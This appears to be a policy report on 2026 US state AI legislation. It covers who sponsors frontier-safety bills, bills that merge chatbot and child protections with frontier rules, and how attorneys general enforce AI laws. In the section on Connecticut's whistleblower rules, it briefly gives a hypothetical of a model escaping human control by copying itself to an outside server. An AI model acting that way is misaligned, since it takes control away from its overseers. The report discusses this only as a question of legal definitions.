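In 2024 she thanked TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, for its help with her earlier protections for artists against digital replicas, but the group still objected to SB 315's rules for its largest members' models. Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that TechNet told an Illinois committee in May 2026 that the bill's audits would force private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

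SB 315 passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which probably helped it more than Edly-Allen's record did.

### Wiener started with frontier risk

Wiener represents San Francisco, where many AI companies are based. Startup founders and people at AI labs asked him to talk about AI safety, and he went to a series of dinners and salons with them. They worried that the public was relying on voluntary promises from the labs. Wiener explained on *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), a podcast on AI law, that SB 1047 came out of those conversations.

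He published an outline of the bill in 2023 and texted it to investors and technology executives, including some he expected to dislike it. Few responded. Opposition did not take off until about three months after he introduced the full bill in early 2024.

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. (In California, outside groups can "sponsor" a bill, and the legislator who introduces it is its "author".) Pirate Wires, a technology publication hostile to the bill, wrote that the Center for AI Safety drafted it "in all but name". Its article *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* also quotes the center's lawyer Nathan Calvin, who said the center set up its lobbying arm after Wiener and other policymakers asked for help. These accounts differ on how much Wiener relied on the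 groups, but both attribute the idea to people worried about advanced AI rather than to an earlier bill on deepfakes or discrimination.

Wiener had fought large technology companies before SB 1047. In 2018 he wrote California's net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favouring some websites over others. He called it a "brutal fight" with the telecom and cable companies, according to Mission Local (2026). That fight probably prepared him for SB 1047 better than a deepfake bill would have, since few companies oppose deepfake bills.

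Scott Wiener's lack of a record on present AI harms may have made his bill, SB 1047, easier to attack. Eight members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto it because, they said, it largely ignored "demonstrable AI risks" such as discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes. Wiener called this "bad-faith whataboutism". The New Republic replied that California already had laws against nonconsensual deepfakes and employment discrimination. Such laws can help a frontier bill by weakening the complaint that legislators are neglecting today's victims, but Newsom still vetoed SB 1047.

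Two of the eight, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters, have since moved towards frontier regulation. Peters cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, and Khanna has proposed legislation that Wiener cites as a model for a federal AI regulator. AI had become much more capable by then, so present-harm laws may have had nothing to do with their change of position.

### Bores and the cost of sponsoring

Bores had spent nearly a decade in technology, including at the data company Palantir, before he took up the RAISE Act, according to *AI Billionaires Pour $10M Into NYC Race to Stop Bores*. A legislator can therefore gain technical knowledge in an earlier career, without first working on simpler AI bills for a few years.

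Sponsoring the RAISE Act brought Bores opposition from Leading the Future, a group of political funds whose donors include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. The group opposed the original bill and later accepted the weaker version. When Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan, it spent roughly $8 million against him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the state Assembly. Lasher led by 39 percent to 35 with 85 percent of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out that the result does not simply show that the industry's money worked. The result also cannot show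 that voters punish support for frontier bills, since both leading candidates had supported one.

Some political groups also back supporters of regulation. Fortune (2026) reported that AI-related political funds had spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections by late June, with nearly $28 million of that coming from groups that favour safety rules. The prospect of such spending could deter some sponsors of chatbot bills from sponsoring frontier bills and encourage others to do so.

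### Two Republican sponsors

Doug Fiefia sold technology for Google before he entered Utah's House of Representatives. He left the company because he came to believe it was exploiting its users' data. In his first session, in 2025, he won nearly unanimous support for a law that lets people delete the data social media companies hold on them, or move it to another platform. He persuaded less technical colleagues by comparing the law to the rule that lets people keep their phone number when they change carriers, according to *He once worked for Big Tech* (Beal-Cvetko, 2025).

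That spring he already expected technology to be "my fight in the Legislature" for as long as he served. He thought governments had acted too late on social media and feared they would do the same with AI. So his interest in AI came before his AI bills.

In January 2026, Utah Representative Fiefia was sponsoring both HB 286, a frontier bill that also covered child safety, and a bill on chatbots' conversations with minors, according to Deseret News (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that on February 12 the White House told the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill unfixable. During the House debate on HB 286, Fiefia told members about a teenager who had died by suicide after using a chatbot. The House majority leader then moved to set the bill aside, and it never got a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026).

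Fiefia used a present harm to argue for a frontier bill, as Max Tegmark's strategy recommends, but the bill failed. The White House's opposition may have mattered more than any argument he could have made. Utah's Republican voters did not seem to hold the bill against him. In June he beat the incumbent, Daniel McCay, in a state Senate primary with 69 percent of the votes in partial results, according to the Daily Herald.

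Sarah Lightner introduced two AI bills in Michigan on June 24, 2025, less than two weeks after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. HB 4668 would require large developers to write safety protocols, protect whistleblowers and hire outside auditors. According to the House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Felonies* (2025), HB 4667 would create new felonies, one of which would carry a mandatory eight-year sentence for developing or possessing an AI system with intent to use it in another crime.

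Pairing the frontier bill, HB 4668, with a conventional criminal penalties bill may have made it more familiar to Republicans. A House committee approved HB 4668 without changes in September 2025, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025), but the bill has not become law.

### Sponsors who stayed with present harms

Most sponsors of present-harm bills never lead a frontier bill, partly because there are far fewer frontier bills to lead. Even some of the most experienced sponsors have not led one.

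Robert Rodriguez wrote Colorado's 2024 AI law and spent two years trying to fix it. Probably few US legislators have learned more about regulating AI, but he has not since sponsored a frontier bill. In Texas, neither Giovanni Capriglione's broad AI bill nor the narrower one that replaced it was about catastrophic risk.

California has several legislators of this kind. When Wiener was asked in 2025 which colleagues understood AI, he named Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, along with Steve Padilla, Jerry McNerney and Josh Becker. He also mentioned Buffy Wicks, who had worked on protecting children on social media. Bauer-Kahan had the most relevant committee post, but Wiener wrote both of the frontier bills that reached the governor. His colleagues may have left the subject to him, as legislators often do when one member has claimed an issue.

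In Michigan, different legislators sponsor the bills on present AI harms and on frontier AI. Dayna Polehanki, a Democratic senator, sponsored a 2026 bill on chatbots, according to LexisNexis (2026), while Lightner, a House Republican, sponsors the frontier bill.

### How knowledge spreads

Advocacy groups have carried much of the knowledge about frontier bills from one state to another. The Secure AI Project, which works on rules for advanced AI, testified for Lightner's bill in Michigan, according to MIRS's *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*, and also helped shape SB 315 in Illinois. Nathan Calvin worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and then on SB 53 for Encode. With such help, a legislator can sponsor a frontier bill without years of experience. Legislators can also copy an existing law, and Massachusetts's S 2630 reproduces the text that California adopted, according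 to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Legislators also learn from each other. Wiener said he had worked with lawmakers from New York and a few other states. NCSL has an AI task force, and a separate multistate group of lawmakers works on AI policy. In 2025, Future Caucus, a non-profit for younger politicians, set up a third group, which Pluribus News' *Q&A* described as a "brain trust" for state AI laws. The group's plans included public hearings, private briefings with experts, and a policy memo written by members of both parties.

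The Future Caucus group has 12 members, six from each party, including Bores and Fiefia (Future Caucus, *Twelve Young Lawmakers Join Forces to Shape State AI Policy*, 2025). The group can't have given Bores the idea for his frontier bill, the RAISE Act, because New York's legislature passed it four months before the group announced its members. It could have influenced Fiefia, who was its co-chair by June 2025 and introduced his frontier bill in January 2026. But Future Caucus sought lawmakers who already cared about technology, and Fiefia plainly did.

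Groups like this may matter because legislators seldom learn about AI by leading a bill with someone from the other party. Brennen found that only 7 percent of the AI laws enacted in the first half of 2026 had primary sponsors from both parties, down from 11 percent in 2025.

Hearings and staff spread knowledge inside a legislature. The Illinois Senate has a committee on AI and social media, so the same members can hear about both children's safety and frontier models. In April 2026, OpenAI told that committee it was open to states leading on frontier rules. Members who had joined because of social media could hear a leading developer accept the kind of law that SB 315 became.

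### Learning or selection

Two things could explain why the same legislator sponsors both kinds of bill. Working on a present-harm bill may teach a legislator about AI and lead to a frontier bill, which would support the normalisation claim. Or legislators who are already interested in AI may sponsor more AI bills of every kind, a selection effect that would occur even if they learned nothing from working on present-harm bills.

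When a legislator sponsors present-harm bills before a frontier bill, the order is weaker evidence than it seems that the earlier bills led to it, because present-harm bills are much more common. Suppose a legislator with a strong interest in AI sponsors four present-harm bills and one frontier bill in random order. At least one present-harm bill would come before the frontier bill four times in five, even if the legislator learned nothing from the earlier work.

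Of the four sponsors whose order of bills is clear, only Edly-Allen moved from present-harm bills to frontier bills. So there is little sign that present-harm bills are the main source of frontier sponsors, though four cases are too few to rule it out. Selection fits Fiefia best, since he had committed himself to regulating technology before he had an AI bill, and it fits Bores too. Wiener doesn't quite fit either explanation, because people from the industry came to him.

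Edly-Allen's career is the best evidence for the learning explanation, but she might have sponsored SB 315 even without her deepfake law. Researchers could separate the two explanations by studying legislators who ended up working on AI more or less by chance. For example, if party leaders assigned some new members to a technology committee they had not asked to join, researchers could compare those members with similar ones assigned to other committees. If the learning explanation is right, more of the first group would later sponsor frontier bills.

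Legislators could also learn about AI by voting on present-harm bills, even if they never sponsor a frontier bill. This matters because a frontier bill needs a majority's votes as well as a sponsor. Illinois's House members had voted on Edly-Allen's deepfake law before they voted unanimously for SB 315, but we can't tell from sponsors' careers whether the earlier vote made the later one easier.

### Wiener's move to Congress

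In November 2026 San Francisco voters elected Wiener to the seat Nancy Pelosi is giving up. He beat Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). His campaign received more than $3 million from Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation and gets much of its money from Anthropic. When opponents criticised the contribution, Wiener answered that he had earned the group's backing by getting AI rules passed before any other American legislator, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026).

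His platform would take SB 53's transparency rules national and go well beyond them. In Scott Wiener's campaign's *AI That Benefits Everyone*, he calls for:

- a federal regulator for AI safety and security, under civilian control
- minimum safety standards, with independent checks that developers meet them
- steep fines, and court orders to stop development at labs that repeatedly and wilfully break the rules
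- protection for whistleblowers at AI companies

Wiener's platform also covers deepfakes, job losses and addictive social media design for children. He has therefore moved from frontier risk towards present harms, the reverse of Edly-Allen's path. A congressional candidate has to appeal to voters with different worries about technology, which may be enough to explain the shift.

Since the election, Wiener has asked for more. On December 3 he said that the new Congress should take "very strong action" on AI within its first 100 days (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). He wants to block recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, at least until strong safeguards exist. He would also cap the computing power companies use for research and training. He opposes broad preemption of state laws and hopes to join a select committee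 on AI if Democrats create one.

Wiener will be a new member of Congress with little seniority, and his expertise does not guarantee him influence (Pho 2026, *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*). His departure also leaves California's legislature without its main sponsor of frontier bills, just as it needs someone to turn Newsom's November recommendations into a bill. Bauer-Kahan, Padilla and McNerney all know the subject from their work on other AI bills. If one of them takes up the recommendations in 2027, California will have its first prominent sponsor of frontier legislation who started with bills on present harms.

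## Bills that combine consumer protection with frontier safety

Connecticut state senator James Maroney, a Democrat, worked on bills against algorithmic discrimination in the 2024 and 2025 sessions. In 2026 he included protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers in a much larger bill on chatbots, hiring software and social media. That year, legislators in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee also wrote bills that combined frontier safety plans with child-protection plans. Combining the subjects may win a frontier provision votes it couldn't get alone, but it also gives opponents of either part a reason to attack the bill.

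### Connecticut's discrimination bills of 2024 and 2025

Maroney's first bill, SB 2 of 2024, was similar to the law Colorado passed that May. *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* (Rice, 2024) lists the bill's duties for developers and deployers and its right for consumers to appeal. Fortune (2024) reported that the bill would also set rules for general-purpose AI systems.

The state Senate passed the bill 24-12 on party lines, according to *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024) by CBIA, the state's main business lobby. Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, thought states should regulate AI together or not at all. House Speaker Matt Ritter, who admired Maroney's expertise, told Connecticut Public (2024), "We're stuck between him and the governor." Lamont then said he would veto the bill, and the House never voted on it. Maroney promised to return with a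 "better bill" and a "bigger coalition", according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat*.

In 2025 Maroney gave up most of the bill's substance to win Lamont over. MultiState's *Connecticut’s AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates* (2025) describes how the Senate removed every duty on developers, the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments. The Senate kept a regulatory sandbox, a programme that lets companies test products under lighter rules, which Lamont had also proposed. Lamont threatened a veto anyway, and the House again declined to vote. Maroney blamed himself for failing to build the bigger coalition.

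### How the 2026 bill got the governor's signature

In 2026 Maroney added other people's bills to his own, SB 5. On April 21 he replaced its text with a long amendment that included a labour committee's rules on hiring software and parts of two bills that Lamont supported, according to CT Mirror (2026). Lamont's bills dealt with the sandbox, chatbots and children's use of social media. If Lamont vetoed SB 5, he would now lose his own proposals too.

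The Senate passed SB 5 that evening by 32-4. The House passed it 131-17 on May 1, and Lamont signed it on May 27, according to LegiScan's *CT SB00005* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) calls the law "a set of separate AI bills linked together".

Maroney linked them because the Senate had numerous AI bills on its calendar and little time left. "We're trying to combine where we can," he told CT Mirror. This is unusually direct evidence for the displacement claim that AI bills compete for floor time. It also shows that a sponsor can respond by merging bills instead of dropping one.

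The merger had drawbacks. One Republican senator complained that the bill was on its third or fourth complete rewrite in about 24 hours. Lamont's social media rules drew opponents who did not object to the rest of the bill, including digital-rights groups that opposed checking every user's age. Business groups mostly criticised the rules on hiring software, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), which summarises testimony from the March hearing.

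Those rules require much less than Maroney wanted in 2024. Employers must tell applicants they use such software, but they don't have to audit it or assess its risks, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* explains. The April amendment also removed a section that would have stopped state agencies from using AI in ways that violated their union contracts. Negotiations therefore weakened the present-harm parts of the bill considerably.

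### What happened to the frontier section

The committee's original text of SB 5, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), already limited its frontier section to whistleblowers. It did not require developers to publish safety frameworks or report incidents to the state. Legislators can't have dropped those requirements in exchange for votes on chatbots that spring, because the committee had left them out before the bargaining over SB 5 began. Maroney may have left them out because he expected Lamont to object, after two years of veto threats.

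Legislators did weaken the whistleblower section. The committee revised the bill on March 16, and the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the frontier rules among those the Senate changed in April. The table compares the committee's original text with the Connecticut General Assembly's final act.

| | Committee's original text | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| A model that evades human control counts as a source of catastrophic risk | Yes | No |
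| Developer must act at once to eliminate a danger that an employee reports, if it confirms the danger | Yes | No |
| Updates to the employee who made the report | Monthly | "Reasonable" |
| State can write detailed regulations | Yes | No |
| Maximum civil penalty per violation | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The change to the definition of catastrophic risk matters most. Suppose a safety researcher warns that a model has copied itself to an outside server and could eventually cause mass deaths. Under the original text, her warning would have concerned a catastrophic risk because the model had escaped control. Under the final law, she also needs reason to think the model might help make a weapon, or might carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without supervision. The law also defines catastrophic risk in terms of a "frontier model", but the section never defines that term.

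A $1,000 penalty is too small to deter a company with revenue above $500 million. The attorney general can also ask a court to order the company to comply. This is a more serious threat because the order stays in force while the company appeals.

Few witnesses said much about this section. Connecticut Voices for Children thought the threshold for catastrophic risk was too high, and an alliance of universities wanted assurance that the rules would not apply to academic research. *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), the announcement from the Office of Governor Ned Lamont, describes the rules on social media, chatbots, hiring and job training but doesn't mention whistleblowers at frontier developers. A section that attracts so little notice is easy to pass inside a popular bill but also easy to weaken.

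Connecticut still gained something from the combination. Unlike New York's RAISE Act, its law protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. The April amendment also added a pilot programme that lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five independent organisations to check compliance with laws on AI and data privacy. Fathom, the verification group behind California's SB 813, had asked the committee for something similar.

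### Two safety plans in one bill

The Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee bills had much stronger frontier provisions than Connecticut's. Utah's HB 286 would have required each large frontier developer to publish and follow a public safety plan covering ten topics that closely match those in California's SB 53. A developer that also ran a popular chatbot that children were likely to use would have had to publish and follow a child-protection plan explaining how it tests for and reduces the risk that the chatbot will injure a child or cause severe distress.

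The two plans would have shared most of their reporting and enforcement rules. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the same state office would have received reports of both kinds of incident, usually within 15 days, and the same fines would have applied, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. HB 286 was stricter than SB 53 in one respect, because it would have required developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights even if nobody had been hurt.

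| | Utah HB 286 | Nebraska LB 1083 | Tennessee HB 1898 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Doug Fiefia | Tanya Storer | Jason Zachary; Ken Yager in the Senate |
| Chatbots that need a child-protection plan | Frontier developers' own, with 1 million monthly users | Any with 10 million monthly US users | Those with 1 million monthly users |
| Furthest stage | House floor debate | Awaiting floor debate | Passed the House |
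| Outcome in 2026 | Set aside in March | Postponed indefinitely on April 17 | Died in the Senate in April |

Utah's bill would not have required a child-protection plan from a start-up that built a companion chatbot on another company's model, however many children used the chatbot. Nebraska's bill avoided this gap by covering large chatbot providers as well as frontier developers.

### How the three bills failed

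Fiefia's bill had broad support at first. In the launch statement, which Utah Policy published as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, he said that 90 percent of Utah voters backed it. PYMNTS reported that the committee approved it unanimously. But a poll about a bill that protects children is weak evidence of support for the bill's frontier safety provisions.

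The White House then declared its opposition to the bill. Its officials spoke to Fiefia several times over two weeks but offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable, according to Axios. Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026) notes that the White House opposed it even though President Trump's December order had hinted that state laws on child safety would be exempt from preemption. Adding child protection to the frontier bill therefore did not prevent White House opposition. The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is a single sentence with no specific objection, so it doesn't show which half of the bill the White House objected to.

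A separate bill might not have done better, since the frontier provisions can't explain the defeat of Utah's Companion Chatbot Safety Act. That bill passed the House 68-1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

Nebraska passed a law on the popular subject but not the combined bill, LB 1083. In the Nebraska Legislature's *Introducer's Statement of Intent*, Storer wrote that she wanted companies to publish how they guard against severe risks to children and the public. She made LB 1083 her priority bill. Each senator can choose only one per session, so combining the two subjects let her prioritize both. A committee sent the bill to the floor on March 24, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026), but it got no further.

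Nebraska's governor approved *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) on April 14. The law combines a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act with rules on the privacy of farm data. Three days later, the legislature indefinitely postponed LB 1083.

This sequence fits the displacement claim better than anything that happened in Utah. Once Nebraska had a chatbot law, supporters of child safety had less need for Storer's bill. But the legislature routinely postpones unfinished bills when a session ends, so LB 1083 may have run out of time. Storer and eight other senators then proposed a study of the same risks, so some interest remained.

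Tennessee's sponsors presented their bill mainly as child protection, according to the Memphis Flyer. It had 15 Republican sponsors and only one from outside the party (LegiScan, *TN HB1898*, 2026). On its way to the House floor it won four votes unanimously and another by 6-3 (FastDemocracy, 2026). NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, opposed the Senate version, telling a committee that the bill's safety plans and audits would conflict with federal policy and hurt startups most (NetChoice, 2026). The complaint about startups is weak for the frontier rules, which applied only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. It is stronger for the chatbot rules, because a fairly small company could run a chatbot with a million users.

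StateScoop reported that the sponsors' bill became much narrower after the White House reviewed it, so the House may have passed a much weaker version than the original. Even with these concessions, the bill did not become law. It reached the Senate on April 20, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists the Senate version as dead on April 24.

### Why combining helps and why it is risky

Suppose a chamber has 100 members. Forty want both chatbot rules and frontier rules, 30 want chatbot rules but mildly dislike frontier rules, and 30 oppose both. A chatbot bill would pass with 70 votes, and a frontier bill would fail with 40. If a sponsor combines the bills, the 30 who want only chatbot rules may accept the frontier rules to get them, and the combined bill would then pass with 70 votes.

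But 60 members would still prefer the bill without its frontier rules, so a vote to remove those rules would pass 60-40. Combining them with chatbot rules protects them only if leaders block such a vote, or if the 40 supporters can credibly threaten to defeat the chatbot rules too. That threat is hard to believe, because few legislators want to explain why they voted against protecting children. If the chatbot rules pass in another bill, as they did in Nebraska, the frontier rules lose this protection entirely.

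The example assumes that the middle group's dislike is mild. Strong opposition from a governor, a large employer or the White House can turn that dislike into a reason to reject the whole bill. Each added subject also brings its own critics. Connecticut's bill succeeded partly because Lamont, the opponent who mattered most, wanted several of the additions. Fiefia had nothing comparable to offer the White House.

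Popular subjects also change who writes the bill. As public interest in AI grows, more politicians want to legislate on it, and they bring their own concerns. The witnesses on Connecticut's bill included unions, restaurants, teachers and health insurers. People worried about catastrophic risk have less influence in a group that large than they had over SB 1047, which they helped start. Greater interest in AI could therefore help frontier provisions become law but also weaken them.

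### Which approach has enacted more

States have enacted far more frontier regulation through stand-alone bills than through combined ones. California, New York and Illinois all passed full frontier laws as stand-alone bills. No state has enacted a combined bill with a full set of frontier duties, and Connecticut's whistleblower section is the only part of the frontier-law template that has become law inside a broader bill.

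Illinois provides the closest comparison within one state. Its legislators also introduced a combined bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which has the same title as Tennessee's. But the frontier law they enacted, SB 315, covers only catastrophic risk. In 2025 California and New York each passed a chatbot law and a frontier law as separate bills, so their legislators did not need to combine the two subjects to pass either one.

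The record doesn't prove that adding consumer protection hurts frontier safety bills, because sponsors combined the two mostly where frontier bills were already likely to fail. The three states with stand-alone laws are under Democratic control. Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee have Republican governors and conservative legislatures, and the White House intervened in at least two of them. Even so, Tennessee's combined bill passed one chamber, while Michigan's stand-alone HB 4668 has not passed the state's Republican-controlled House. The child safety provisions may have helped Tennessee's bill pass, but the narrowing of the bill may also have helped.

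## Enforcement when one office has many AI statutes

The state attorney general usually enforces AI laws, whether a legislature passes one combined law or several separate ones. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the 2026 law on automated decisions, so a rejected job applicant can't sue under it, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains. California's legislature has also assigned enforcement of various AI laws to the state's attorney general, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

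When one office enforces many AI laws, chatbot and hiring cases could leave no staff free to check on frontier developers, so present-harm laws could hinder a frontier law even after it passes. They could also help it by giving the office a reason to recruit lawyers and technical staff who can later take on frontier cases.

### The work a new law creates

Much of the work comes before anyone breaks the law. The attorney general's staff may have to write rules that explain vague parts of the statute, hold hearings, answer comments, and read any reports the law requires companies to file. Staff also sort complaints and decide which to investigate, sometimes using a subpoena to order a company to hand over documents or testimony. Under Colorado's new law, they must then usually give the company 60 days to fix the problem before suing for penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

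The office also has to defend the laws in court. Before xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, it sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over a law that requires developers to disclose their training data. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The law was one of the 18 that Newsom signed in 2024, and xAI sued before it took effect. A narrow AI law can therefore take up the time of an attorney general's lawyers before they have enforced it against anyone.

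### What Colorado paid for

Colorado's nonpartisan legislative staff publish a fiscal note on each bill, estimating what it will cost the state and how many posts it will need. The bill on automated decisions gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and 0.4 of an assistant attorney general, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026). That pays for one lawyer two days a week for one budget year to consult affected groups and write the rules. Insurance and other overheads add $10,096. The chatbot law that Governor Polis signed the same year provided no money or posts, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263 Fiscal Note* (2026).

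| | Automated decisions (SB 26-189) | Chatbots (HB 26-1263) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Required by January 1, 2027 | Optional |
| Reports from companies | None every year | Yearly from July 2027; the department must publish them |
| Reports to the legislature | Yearly from January 2028, on enforcement | None listed |
| New money for the department, 2026-27 | $46,190 | $0 |
| New posts, 2026-27 | 0.4 | 0 |
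| New posts, 2027-28 | 0 | 0 |

The two laws share 0.4 of a new position in the first year, or 0.2 each, and have none after that. The temporary funding ends with Colorado's budget year on June 30, 2027, the day before chatbot companies start filing their yearly reports.

The ratio makes the shortage look worse than it is, because a fiscal note counts only new resources. The department already has lawyers who handle deceptive trade practices, and legislative staff expect them to handle AI complaints alongside their other cases. The department also licenses debt collectors and student loan servicers, so an AI complaint will probably compete mostly with complaints unrelated to AI, much as AI bills in a fiscal committee compete mostly with bills on other subjects.

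The estimates may also be too low. The fiscal note on automated decisions assumes that companies will obey the law and that few cases will reach the courts. Colorado Joint Budget Committee's *SB26-189 JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026) reports that an earlier estimate for the same bill, $100,403 and 0.8 of a post, fell by about half after the department supplied new information. A low cost estimate makes a bill easier to pass, so its supporters have little reason to ask for a larger staff.

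Colorado had budgeted in much the same way for its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado Legislative Council Staff expected the attorney general's department to review complaints and receive companies' disclosures of discrimination risk without extra money. The state courts asked for more staff because their probation division uses software that gives each person on probation a risk score. They requested seven posts and got half of one to comply with the law, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025). The attorney general got less than that in 2026 to write rules for the state's employers, landlords and lenders.

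A third AI law from 2026, on psychotherapy, added no positions at any state agency, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1195 Fiscal Note* (2026).

### One set of rules for two laws

Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser's department chose to write rules for the chatbot law, although it did not have to. The law requires chatbot companies to report any extra metrics the attorney general considers necessary but does not specify them. Weiser thought rules would make this requirement clearer, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The department covered automated decision-making and chatbots in one draft and scheduled one hearing, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). This saved a second round of notices and comments.

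The timetable was still tight. The department took informal comments until July 13 and filed its first draft on August 11. It planned to circulate a revised draft by September 23 but did so on October 6. The hearing began on October 26, less than ten weeks before both laws take effect.

Technology companies, banks and other businesses complained about the short time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The department had answered this complaint in a letter with the revised draft, promising to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and to use discretion while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that this promise doesn't bind the department later and that nobody has defined those violations. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, or a formal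 grace period. Weiser's term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide how to interpret the promise.

Consumer groups wanted stricter rules. Kara Williams, a lawyer for EPIC, told the hearing that many of the draft rules would let companies using these systems "continue to avoid responsibility".

The department's promise is weak evidence of a staff shortage. An understaffed office would have good reason to pursue only the worst cases. An employer that forgot to tell applicants about its software would probably hear nothing from the department. But agencies often start gently with a new law even when they have enough staff, and the court order in xAI's lawsuit has suspended enforcement for now.

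The number of organisations the law covers is better evidence. California's rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on January 1, apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue. Colorado's law has no size threshold and also covers nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Weiser's successor will therefore have to supervise any organisation in the state, however small, that lets software influence decisions about jobs, loans or housing, whereas a frontier law covers a handful of companies.

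Laws enforced by the same office can also overlap. In *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking*, the Future of Privacy Forum asked the department to align the new law's definitions and consumer rights with those in the Colorado Privacy Act. The department would not have this extra work if it had only one such law, but staff who know the Privacy Act should find the new law easier to learn.

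### New York City's hiring law

New York City has had more time than Colorado to enforce its AI law, but has enforced it badly. Local Law 144 applies to software that employers use to help choose whom to hire or promote. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Each audit compares how the software treats people of different races and genders. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

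In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 possible violations. The city agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance documents. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency also took complaints inconsistently, kept incomplete records and seldom looked for violations on its own initiative. The agency has agreed to follow most of the comptroller's recommendations.

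The audit is good evidence that an agency can lack the capacity to enforce an AI law. It doesn't show that enforcing one AI law takes capacity away from enforcing others, because it covered only one. Some of the failures, such as poor records, had little to do with technical skill, so hiring computer scientists would not have fixed them.

The agency's reliance on complaints may have mattered more, since rejected applicants seldom know enough to complain. The public is even less able to see whether a frontier developer follows its own safety plan. The city agency missed problems in fairly simple hiring audits, so a state office would probably need more expertise to judge a developer's tests for bioweapon risk.

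### Which offices handle frontier laws

Under each of the three frontier laws, one office receives incident reports and an attorney general can sue. In California, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with fires and earthquakes. Its cybersecurity center runs the reporting channel, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The center also receives summaries of developers' own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law firm O'Melveny explains that only the attorney general can seek penalties from large developers that break the law.

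Journalists can't get the incident reports through public records requests. Legislators and the governor can see them, but possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters. The emergency office will start reporting on the incidents in 2027. Until then, outsiders have little way to tell whether the office is overworked or idle.

Dividing the work partly protects frontier enforcement from being crowded out by other AI cases. If Bonta's lawyers spend a month on a chatbot case, the emergency office can still read incident reports. The drawback is that different people read the reports and bring the lawsuits.

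New York put its new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and is used to demanding documents from rich companies. Developers must also register, so the office will at least know whom it supervises. In Illinois, reports of frontier AI incidents go to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general, whose office also handles consumer fraud complaints. The yearly audits that begin in 2028 should relieve the attorney general's office of some technical checking, because developers will have to pay outside auditors to do it.

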